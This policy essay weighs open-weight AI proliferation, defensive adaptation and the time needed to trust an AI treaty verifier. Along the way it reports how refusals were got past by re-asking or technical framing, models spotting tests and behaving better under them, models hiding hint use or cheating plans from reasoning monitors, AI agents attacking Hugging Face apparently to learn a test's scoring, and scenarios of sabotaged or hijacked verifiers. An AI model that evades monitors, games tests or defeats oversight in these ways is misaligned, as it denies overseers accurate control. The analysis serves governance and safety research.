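Open release is the fastest way for a capability to spread. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares how long developers have waited between announcing a model and publishing it. OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2, Moonshot took eleven days with Kimi K3, and DeepSeek published R1 on the day it announced it. An agreement could stop open release more easily than any other form of spread, because publication is visible and the company responsible is known and can be punished by some government. But the American and Chinese governments both currently encourage open release. The American AI Action Plan of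 July 2025 supports open-weight models, and a Chinese plan of the same year calls for cross-border open-source communities. Neither government could stop open release alone, since American chip controls can't prevent a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

A developer can also train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The developer needs only access to the stronger model, and if the company that runs it refuses, may be able to buy access through a middleman. An agreement could require companies to check their customers' identities and look for large-scale copying. Keeping the most dangerous skills out of public services would help more, because developers could not then collect answers that demonstrate those skills. Distillation may also have limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests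 that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind at exploiting software flaws.

Theft removes almost all of the lag, because a stolen model works as well as the original. An agreement could set security standards for laboratories, and inspectors could test whether laboratories meet them. A promise by two governments not to steal from each other would be much harder to check, because a government that stole a model successfully would have strong reason to hide it.

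Another team may also discover the same methods independently, especially once it knows the result is possible. Limits on training runs and records of chip sales help most here, because a team with the right idea still needs the hardware. But the hardware requirement falls as computation gets cheaper. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier. To slow this decline, an agreement would also have to limit research into more efficient methods.

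Closing one route gains little time if the others stay open. In Commey's model, each route gives an actor a constant chance per year of obtaining the capability, and these chances add up. Suppose each of the five routes would take ten years on average if it were the only one. Someone trying all five would succeed in two years on average. Closing one route would raise that average to two and a half years, and closing three would raise it to five. In reality the routes are not independent, since a thief who publishes a stolen model gives everyone else access to it. But the arithmetic shows why a treaty that covers only training runs could be well enforced and still gain little time.

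### When a capability falls below the limit

Suppose a capability needs a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP today, and an agreement bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. Anyone can legally train a model with that capability once the compute required has fallen a hundredfold. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, this takes log 100 divided by log *g* years. Published estimates of *g* range from about 3 to about 60.

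| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until it drops below the 10²⁴ ban | Time until it drops below 10²², where monitoring starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Governments would have four years before they needed to lower the ban's threshold at the slow end, and about a year at the fast end. At the fast end, the training run would in two years be too small even to require monitoring.

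The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a figure of 2.8 times a year from earlier work by Anson Ho and colleagues on how well models predict text. An estimate based on exam-style tests can be much higher, because it also captures better training data and extra training that improves reasoning more than text prediction. Estimates also depend on whether they track the leading companies or those catching up. A follower can match a stronger model with very little computation by training on its answers, and an estimate based on the follower leaves out the computation that went into the stronger model.

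The higher figures are relevant to a treaty if followers will have a model to copy. If the treaty keeps anyone from building the dangerous model, a slower rate may be the better estimate, because developers would have to find the capability without a stronger model to learn from.

Extending any of these rates for several years is risky. At 60 times a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need less than 5 × 10²⁰ in three years. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could do that in about two weeks. It's hard to believe such a rapid fall could continue for long. Some efficiency gains may also appear only in very large runs, which the agreement would prohibit. Researchers also make many of their discoveries by running experiments on hardware it would restrict. AI systems that do research themselves could instead speed up the gains.

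Training also gets cheaper because the price of computation falls. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year. Combined with their 2.8-fold yearly fall in required FLOP, this cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 each year, so a $100 million training run would cost $1 million after about 3.4 years. Restrictions on chip sales could slow the fall in price, but they wouldn't affect improvements in algorithms.

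### Having a model and doing harm with it

Anyone who downloads a dangerous model still has to run it, use it competently and get past whatever defences exist. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, so most people would have to rent the hardware to run it. Smaller models don't have this barrier. AISI estimated that a long attempt to attack its simulated network would cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These estimates use advertised prices for running the models and leave out the cost of skilled people and of getting into a real target.

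Refusals are a weak barrier. V4 Pro sometimes declined hacking tasks, but it complied after the testers asked a few more times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that were openly malicious but never refused to develop an exploit when the request was presented as a technical task. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. People who run a model on their own machines can remove its refusals altogether.

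The remaining obstacles are more practical. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A real attacker also has to choose a target, get in and stay hidden. Still, some attackers already use open models. Researchers at Dream, a cybersecurity company, found that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

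Biology requires manual skill as well as information. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome. This is the best evidence so far that a capable chatbot does not by itself turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker, and it should count against claims that anybody with a downloaded model can make a weapon.

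A trial of this size could still miss an important effect. Suppose 5 per cent of novices succeed without AI and AI doubles that to 10 per cent. With about 76 people in each group, the researchers would expect roughly four successes without AI and eight with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. But if thousands of people tried, a doubling would matter a great deal.

The trial also cannot show what newer models do. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. By April 2026 an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6, and the best closed models had passed 159. A general index is a poor measure of how much a model helps with laboratory work, but it suggests that the trial tested roughly what anyone could download less than a year later, not what the best models could do by then. The trial also did not include people with laboratory training, who may be better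 at spotting a model's mistakes and asking it useful questions.

### Using the adaptation window

Defenders can use the gap between possession and harm to prepare. If a capability will spread within months, its first appearance at the frontier is a warning, and defenders have the adaptation window to act on it. Companies can use the newest closed models to find and repair flaws in widely used software before criminals have a model of the same strength. AISI describes the open-weight lag as preparation time for defenders.

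Adaptation is politically far easier for governments than the alternatives. A country can begin without an agreement or any trust in its rival, and nobody has to verify that it is patching its own hospitals' software. The same repairs help against a foreign army, a criminal gang and an AI agent that has escaped its test environment. They also remain useful if a treaty collapses, whereas a treaty that delayed the capability for five years would leave an unprepared country just as exposed when the delay ended.

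Some of this adaptation has begun. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that collects software flaws found with AI's help, checks them and passes them to the organisations that need to act. The announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws. In August, Axios reported that Z.ai was limiting GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. By mid-October Epoch AI ranked it the top open-weight model for hacking, so the partners' head start seems to have lasted a few months at most.

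Commey gives a formula for the chance that such a head start works. Defenders finish deploying their protection at an average rate of μ per year, while capable attackers obtain an equivalent model at a rate of λ. If the developer publishes the model after τ years, the chance that a typical defender finishes before both the attackers and the publication is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In Commey's example, deployment takes about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers need about a year (λ = 0.95). With a four-month window, the defender is ready in time in about 50 per cent of cases. Doubling the window raises that to 65 per cent, while halving the deployment time and keeping the four-month window raises it to 72 per cent. On these numbers, a government gains more by making hospitals install updates twice as fast than by delaying publication for twice as long.

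Commey's rates are illustrative, not measured, and the formula describes a single typical defender, whereas a large organisation can be mostly secure and still be breached through one forgotten server. If attackers are quick and defenders slow, even a long window helps very little. With λ at 4 and μ at 0.5, a one-year window gives the defender only an 11 per cent chance, and no window could raise it above one in nine.

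### Whom a restriction delays

Commey points out that restricting access to a model may hold defenders back for longer than the attackers it is meant to hinder. An intelligence service can steal the model, imitate it, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign equivalent, while a small hospital or a volunteer maintaining free software usually can't. Commey calls this asymmetric proliferation.

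In the example, capable attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a restricted model, and ordinary defenders take about 1.43. One year after the developer decides to withhold the model, an attacker therefore has a 61 per cent chance of having an equivalent, and a defender has a 50 per cent chance. Immediate publication would have raised both chances to 100 per cent, so defenders would have gained more (50 percentage points, compared with 39 for attackers).

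When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, restrictions on AI models slowed the defenders but did not stop the attackers. The company's security team needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. This was one incident, described mostly by the companies involved, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen. An AI company could also solve the problem without publishing anything, by giving verified emergency teams a version of its model that does not refuse.

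Publication also helps a third group, people with few resources who would misuse a model if it were easy to get. Almost none of them could have found a substitute, so publication gives them nearly the whole capability at once. If there are many of them, or each can do a lot of damage, restricting access may still be right even though it barely slows a foreign intelligence service.

Commey compares four policies:

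- keeping the model under the developer's control;
- giving selected defenders early access and then publishing;
- publishing with safeguards that a skilled user can remove;
- publishing with almost none.

Under Commey's baseline assumptions, early access for defenders ranks first, followed by publication with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, publication with safeguards ranks first in 43.6 per cent, early access in 31.3 per cent, permanent control in 18.3 per cent and publication with few safeguards in 6.8 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and when Commey widens the ranges of the assumptions, permanent control ranks first in 32.3 per cent of cases, almost as often as publication with safeguards.

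The model therefore does not show that publication is better, only which facts would settle the question, and most of those are missing. Nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders take to find substitutes, or how many people would misuse an AI model only if it were freely available. The open-weight lag cannot replace these measurements, because it records when models appear, not when particular people can use them. Until someone collects those figures, a claim that restriction "buys time" is incomplete unless it specifies who gains the time.

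Attackers in Commey's example find substitutes quickly because rival laboratories and foreign companies keep producing them, so restriction by one country or one company doesn't delay them. If the United States and China both stopped publishing the most dangerous models and protected them well under a verified treaty, attackers would take longer to find a substitute, and restriction would start to work as its supporters intend.

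### Whether spending keeps the frontier ahead

Governments might accept the spread of today's capabilities if the best-funded laboratories stayed far enough ahead to protect everyone else. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this lead over "meek" models, which developers build on a small fixed budget, will shrink.

The argument rests on a measure called loss, which records how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Past experience suggests that loss falls with the amount of computation, *C*, according to

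loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computation can lower. Ten times as much computation cuts the part above the floor by about 30 per cent, so each further tenfold increase removes less than the last.

Two hypothetical developers each start by spending $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. One keeps spending $1,000 a year, while the other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit equally from better algorithms and cheaper chips. The bigger spender's advantage grows at first, peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, and then shrinks. After ten years the bigger spender is paying more than 300,000 times as much for an advantage of about 0.09, and after twenty years the advantage is about 0.01.

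The same thing happens faster when people only want to run a model rather than train one. Gundlach and colleagues use a cautious estimate that a fixed price buys a model nine times larger each year. On one widely used test, the gap in scores between the best models and the best cheap ones has narrowed sharply, which supports this estimate. Their data on training are less helpful, because when they compare models of a fixed size, the gap looks constant or even seems to be growing.

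Epoch AI's figures do not show convergence either. The average gap between open and closed models was 7 points in its earlier analysis and 8 in the first months of 2026. These figures test the theory only indirectly, because the companies behind the best open models spend far more than a fixed small budget, and the gap is measured in index points rather than loss. But the recent record gives little support to a policy that relies on the gap disappearing soon.

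The theory also may not apply to newer ways of training. Its floor exists because a model can learn only so much from predicting human text. Models that learn by trial and error, or from data that other models generate, can acquire skills that the text does not contain, and Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their result applies there. A tiny difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in ability. Very little ordinary text involves arithmetic, so a model that can't add would have only a slightly higher average loss. Even a small advantage may decide a contest between an attacker and a defender.

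If the argument is right, limits on computing power would be less effective, because those aimed at giant data centres would miss cheap models that are nearly as good. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to control data, algorithms or research instead. They also describe a "governance window", the period in which a few large organisations have a clear lead and can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them.

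Convergence would also make adaptation harder, because adaptation relies on defenders having better models than attackers for a while. If a cheap model becomes almost as good as the best one, defenders lose that advantage and have to rely on other strengths, such as knowing their own systems better than outsiders do and being able to repair them before an attack begins.

### Attacks without an affordable defence

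Software should be one of the easier things to defend, because a company can fix a flaw once and send the update to everybody. But the fix can also help attackers. Browser makers often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and anyone can compare it with the old code to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, and that the attacks needed only one click from the user. Browser makers can shorten the delay, but many organisations update their equipment far more slowly than browsers are updated.

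A similar disagreement followed the Hugging Face attack. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, called this overstated and said that the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities. They may both be right, but about different targets. A technology company with its own security engineers can use an open model within hours, but a hospital can't adapt in the week it can take a ransomware gang to change its methods.

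Biology is the hardest case for adaptation. Suppose cases of a new disease double every three days, and the first vaccine takes 100 days to produce. One case could in principle become more than eight billion in 99 days. Real epidemics slow down as people recover or avoid each other, but the vaccine would still arrive after much of the damage was done. Defences that work against any airborne disease, such as better ventilation and stockpiles of good masks, would have to be in place in millions of buildings beforehand. A government would be paying for protection against something that might never happen.

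In Commey's model, publishing a capability that is much more useful for attack than for defence can help attackers more, even when they would have found a substitute sooner than defenders. In one example, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the AI model is five times as useful to them. After a year, publication has still added more to the attackers' capability than to the defenders'. A large permanent loss can also make restriction the best choice, however quickly attackers find substitutes.

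Adaptation is therefore a good response to hacking that causes repairable damage, but not to a weapon that could kill millions before anyone could respond. The risk of such a weapon gives governments a reason to restrict a few capabilities for as long as they can, even if that hinders defenders somewhat. Governments also have a reason to control the genetic material and equipment needed for a biological weapon, because nobody can download them. Firms that sell synthetic DNA can check what their customers order, and an AI verifier could help confirm that firms in every country were doing so, even after the models had spread.

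## How fast trust in a verifier can be earned

An agreement gives governments perhaps one to four years before better algorithms make a banned capability achievable within the agreement's computing limit. In that time, engineers have to build a monitoring system, inspectors have to gather evidence that the verifier is reliable, and governments have to accept its findings. Some of this work can overlap, and some can start before anyone signs a treaty.

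*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a pause could last before cheating becomes too tempting. A leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to match the leader's AI. After two years it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have far more chips. The leader would have less time to respond, so deterring a secret project would take more monitoring. From month 18.9, that monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to at least one of the countries.

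If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the two countries would have no reason to start one. Gan calls these numbers illustrative, and they depend on assumed values for what each country gains and loses, but they give a sense of scale for the delays that follow. By comparison, Plan A's pause is meant to last five years.

### Building the monitoring system

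Published estimates of how long the technology would take run from one year to about five.

| Estimate | Time needed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, November 2024 | Under two years to design and test | One device that technicians could add to existing chips; most other methods need years of research |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025 | "A few years"; feasible after five years of serious effort | Rules on computation in data centres |
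| *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, July 2025 | No overall date | Six separate layers of checks on large-scale computing |
| Plan A, July 2026 | One to two years | Devices that monitor licensed data centres |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different tasks. The Oxford group deliberately chose a hard case, assuming that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to govern even that work. Plan A's figure covers the devices, which human auditors would check for tampering.

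The Oxford estimate also runs from the start of a serious effort. In April 2026, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* described the field as "still tiny" and short of talent and money. Three months later, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

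Plan A's own assessment of its technology is less encouraging than a timeline of one to two years suggests. Friedman reports that, by this assessment, many essential systems do not yet exist. Core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and preventing secrets from leaking through side channels, such as a chip's power use, either has not started or is not on track. The scenario nevertheless goes from immature prototypes to near-total accounting of the world's AI chips in about three years.

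Engineers have working versions of some parts. Recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which lets a chip process data without exposing it to outsiders. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic used this kind of technology to run code on private data from more than one organisation, and each party could inspect the code. Ben Harack, who describes the demonstration in the Lawfare proposal, thinks the method is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China.

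Other monitors sit outside the chips. A network tap copies the data that passes between a group of chips and the outside world. A simple device then reduces each piece of the copy to a short fingerprint, which fixes the record without disclosing its contents. Later, an inspector picks fingerprints at random, the data centre supplies the original inputs, and an isolated computer repeats the calculation to check whether the result matches. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such a design. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring devices and publishes its findings, including negative ones.

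A cruder method limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. Training normally requires chips to exchange enormous updates, while a chatbot's answers are short. At ten megabytes a second, a trillion-byte update would take about 28 hours to send. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from ordinary use. But developers are finding ways to train with much less communication, and nobody knows how well these methods would work for the largest models.

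Much of the rest has been proposed but not built. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would capture a cluster's traffic, but does not address undeclared computers. The Oxford scheme would need a new data centre, verified by both sides, where the most sensitive checks could run. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists more basic uncertainties, including whether a split optical signal would need amplifying and whether factories could produce secure taps in time.

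A treaty could begin with human inspectors and add devices later, because people could start much sooner. MIRI's *Summary* of the 2024 study points out that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. Whistleblower schemes and interviews also need little preparation, though they work less well when only a few loyal people know about a violation. A mutually trusted AI evaluator would probably come last, since according to the 2024 study it would require favourable developments in AI.

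### Thirty thousand clean trials

Once an AI judge exists, both governments will want to know how often it gets a case wrong. If its failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct judgements in a row in independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. So *n* such trials with no failures give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 real cases a month |
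|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 25 years |

A single failure makes the wait much longer because it raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 trials, or 39 years. The 18.9 months in Gan's example would produce 1,890 cases. If the verifier judged all of them correctly, governments could conclude only that it fails less than about once in 630 cases.

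The acceptable failure rate depends on what the verifier is allowed to do. If it only sorts readings for human inspectors, 300 clean trials may be enough. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, it would make about one mistake a month, which the inspectors could correct. If its rulings shut down chips automatically, a mistake each month could wreck the agreement. The verifier could therefore take months to earn the lower levels of authority and decades to earn the higher ones.

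Real cases also provide little evidence about missed violations, because most states will comply most of the time. If one case in a thousand involves cheating, the verifier would have faced about 30 violations after 25 years and 30,000 cases. Even if it caught every one, its miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent. Observers might not know that it had caught them all, because a missed violation may never come to light.

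The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If 30,000 simulated cases are variations on 300 basic scenarios, and the verifier handles either all or none of the variations on each scenario correctly, the cases provide only about as much evidence as 300 independent trials. In addition, a state that wants to cheat will look for the method the verifier handles worst, so its chance of success could be far higher than the verifier's average failure rate.

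Random checks on a data centre's records avoid much of this difficulty. The operator must commit to the record before it knows which parts the inspector will choose, so it cannot steer the inspector towards the accurate ones. If 3,000 randomly chosen calculations all match, less than about 0.1 per cent of those recorded are false. An automated system might complete that many checks in a day. Governments could therefore learn quickly whether a declared record is accurate, but they would need much longer to trust an AI's judgement about what the record means.

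### Tests that a model can recognise

Simulation could supply 30,000 cases in a day. But they would be good evidence only if the verifier behaved the same way in simulated cases as in real ones, which is doubtful because it may be able to tell when it is being tested.

In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave AI models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked the models to tell the two apart. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people. Developers have since released much more capable models, so Gemini's figure may understate how well current models can recognise tests.

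Recognising a test can also change what a model does. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that special training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent. They found that the model broke rules less when its written reasoning showed that it recognised a test, so part of the improvement might disappear in real use.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the agents' hacking test was scored. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* recounts that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing. If a developer can be that slow to notice what its own test has caused, two rival governments should be cautious about relying on clean test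 results.

Suppose a verifier recognises nine out of ten simulated cases as simulations and always behaves well in those. In a clean run of 30,000 simulations, only 3,000 then provide evidence about deliberate misconduct, so the run rules out a misconduct rate of 1 in 1,000, but not 1 in 10,000. If the verifier recognises every simulation, the run provides no evidence about deliberate misconduct. It still provides evidence of competence, since a model that can't spot a forged record in real life won't spot it in a test either.

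Inspectors might learn more by reading the reasoning that many models write out before answering. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well an overseer can detect misconduct this way. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers put hints in questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The same year, OpenAI's researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, and it learned to cheat without writing about them.

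Training can therefore reduce monitorability even if no developer intends it. These experiments show how the decline can happen but not how far it has gone, because they used older models and none tested a treaty verifier. *Introducing Plan A* expresses the hope that a slowdown would remove the competitive pressure towards unreadable reasoning. MIRI also thinks that testing methods might catch up if frontier progress slowed, but wrote in March 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

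Inspectors could avoid the problem by hiding tests among real cases. Each government might secretly set up a forbidden cluster of chips on its own territory, tell a few trusted officials on the other side in advance, and see whether the verifier finds it. These tests would be hard for a model to recognise because the chips and their power use would be real, but they would also be slow and expensive. If the two governments ran ten a year between them, they would need 30 years to complete the 300 trials without a miss that would show the verifier misses fewer than 1 in 100.

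### Freezing the verifier or updating it

A verifier's long record is useful only while the same version is in service. If engineers retrain the verifier, its old results may not apply, because training that improves one skill can damage another or introduce a hidden flaw. Strictly, the count of cases should restart at zero after each update. A verifier that judges 100 real cases a month and is updated every six months would never have more than 600 cases behind its current version. Even a perfect record over those cases could show only that it fails less than about once in 200 cases.

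Freezing the verifier would preserve its track record, but that record would cover only older methods of deception, and the people trying to deceive it would keep improving. A state could practise against its own copy of the frozen model until it found a forgery that worked, and it could use newer AI to produce the forgery. Since open-weight models follow close behind the frontier, even a small state could soon have a better model than a verifier frozen two years earlier.

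A treaty that capped everyone's AI would slow this down, but people could still find new ways to cheat with the models they already had.

The two sides could compromise by running the new version alongside the old one before replacing it. They could also test the new version on all 30,000 archived cases, which might take hours where the original cases took years. If it agreed with the old verifier on every case, they could extend some of their trust in the old one to the new one. But archived cases contain only the tricks that people had already tried, and the new version might do well on them because it had seen them during training.

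Engineers could also freeze some parts of the system and update others. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. The devices that record and fingerprint traffic are deliberately simple, so governments could leave them unchanged for years while replacing the AI that interprets the records. A newer AI could also re-examine old evidence and find violations that an earlier one had missed. But by then, the forbidden model might have been in use for years.

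Keeping the evidence is also risky, because a better AI could search it for military or commercial secrets that nobody could extract when the inspectors collected it.

### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side needed some inspections, but every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The negotiators failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

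An AI verifier could produce the same kind of dispute. One government might accept proof that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases, while the other insists on 1 in 10,000. Meeting the stricter standard would require 27,000 more trials without a failure, which would take more than 22 years at 100 a month. Both demands would be reasonable, and the governments could not decide between them by measurement.

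Opponents of a treaty can also use real uncertainty to block it. In the test-ban debate, some warned that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how well it would work depended on the geology, construction and what other traces the explosion would leave. Opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Daley expects similar arguments over how large an undeclared training run the verification system must detect, and how quickly.

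His main argument is that better monitoring can make these disputes worse, because improvements in analysis also help spies. Even if a data centre regularly reports only how many chips are in use, a good enough AI could combine those reports with satellite images, power records and job advertisements to work out when a laboratory starts its experiments and how fast the country could mobilise its computers in a crisis. A government that fears this will provide less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The other side's sceptics will use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the fear of spying worse.

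A verifier that can answer only YES or NO would disclose much less than a human inspector, but a long series of answers can still reveal a pattern, such as when a company trains its models. Daley wants designers to show that a system can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what the system collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six small verification tasks. Nobody has shown that leaks can be reduced in the same way across a whole treaty, against a state trying to extract secrets.

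Gan's model leaves out these losses because it includes only the resources that monitoring uses. If both governments valued the secrets they lost as much as those resources, their total cost would double. In Gan's example, that would rule out an agreement from the first day.

But better monitoring has also made treaties possible. The Oxford group notes that new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and eventually enabled the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Daley's loop therefore could happen but is not inevitable, and governments have not yet tested it in a real negotiation over AI. His argument also assumes that the states already want some kind of deal.

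Scientists from rival countries can prepare for a treaty before their governments agree on it. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing seismic methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That treaty opened for signature in 1996, 33 years after the dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections. The group also worked within an existing arms-control system, which AI lacks.

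Daley thinks AI needs the same kind of joint testing in much shorter rounds. Chip makers, laboratories, security agencies and independent scientists would test what each system can detect, what it leaks and how soon it gives a warning. They could start unofficially, before governments commit to a standard. Officials would then have a common set of results to argue about, although they would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

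Governments would also have to keep accepting the verifier after signing. According to Friedman, Plan A's own analysis gives a roughly 48 per cent chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the agreement would have only about a one in five chance of avoiding that outcome for the 25 years that 30,000 real cases would take.

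### Whether AI can shorten the wait

The main hope for building trust faster is that AI will do much of the work. It could design monitoring devices, search them for weaknesses, and help solve the alignment problem that makes an AI judge hard to trust. According to Plan A, its AIs could do tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work once they are trustworthy enough.

Mathematics provides the best evidence for this hope. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that a computer can check. Tech Policy Press notes that anyone can download the proofs and verify them in minutes. Nobody has to trust the model, because a false proof would fail the check. Some verification problems have a similar form. An AI might find a cheaper way to prove that a computer ran the agreed program, or prove that a monitoring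 device's software follows its specification. If this halved the cost of monitoring, it would add more than a year to the pause in Gan's example.

AI already helps in more ordinary ways. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check algebra and to write the simulation code, then checked all its output. This probably saved time, but a person still had to take responsibility for the result. Checking also becomes harder as the work gets longer and less mathematical.

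Much of what a verifier needs cannot be checked quickly. A proof about a device's software does not show that the factory built the device correctly, or that nobody opened it afterwards. An AI could produce a persuasive but flawed argument that a new verifier is safe, and human reviewers might take months to find the mistake.

A further difficulty with alignment research is that the AIs doing it may themselves be misaligned. *Introducing Plan A* calls this a bootstrapping problem, because people must get useful work from AIs they do not yet trust in order to make those AIs more trustworthy. A misaligned AI could propose a method that looks sound but leaves its own flaws in place. Plan A would rely on its control measures at first and have the AIs begin by researching how to stop them from faking good work. This could succeed, since current models do useful research despite being imperfect.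 If it failed, the verifier's builders would be relying on research they should not have trusted.

In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo says alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. He expects that people will not solve it in time under current conditions.

Even very fast research would leave the time needed to make and install the devices and test them on real cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that a verifier needs three years of research, one year to make and install the devices, and two and a half years of real cases to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. AI that did the research ten times as fast would cut the total from 6.5 years to 3.8. If the research took no time, the total would still be 3.5 years.

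The same AI would also speed up the work the verifier is supposed to police. It could find more efficient training methods, help a covert project and invent new ways to forge records. If it halved both the time needed to build a verifier and the time before the dangerous capability spread, the verifier would be no more likely to be ready first. Governments could improve the verifier's chances by giving verification research the best models and plenty of computing power while limiting research on more capable AI. But until the verifier was ready, they would need human inspectors to check that both sides kept to those limits.

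## The costs of handing over too early and too late

While governments wait until they can trust a verifier, they remain exposed to the dangers it is supposed to remove. If they hand over verification sooner, they rely on a system they have barely tested. Handing over too late or too early could be catastrophic, and a precaution against one usually makes the other more likely.

### When the handover comes too early

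Suppose the United States and China give an AI enforcer the power to shut down chips and destroy hidden data centres after only one year of good results. The enforcer might still be bad at part of its job. For example, it may have learned to recognise forbidden training runs from the electricity use of chips that both countries have since replaced, so that it now mistakes a weather simulation for a violation. Engineers can fix an error like this if they still have access to the system.

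Sabotage is harder to find because somebody designed the flaw to escape notice. An enforcer secretly loyal to one government might make no mistakes for years, then obey that government in a crisis and disarm the other.

A system could also be sound at the handover and go wrong later. Redwood Research points out that an AI doing the equivalent of decades of human work has to stay aligned as it learns and reflects, and that an input that hijacks one copy might spread to others. If copies of one model monitor every site, a single hijack could disable monitoring at all of them.

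False alarms do the most damage when penalties are automatic. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a real violation, and the verifier catches every violation but also wrongly accuses one honest party in 1,000. The verifier is right 99.9 per cent of the time, yet about half of its accusations are false. If each accusation shuts down a tenth of a state's chips for ninety days, an innocent state loses the equivalent of nine days of its entire computing power. The state could survive that but might see the penalty as an attack disguised as law enforcement. If it then expelled inspectors, the verifier would correctly report a violation and impose another penalty.

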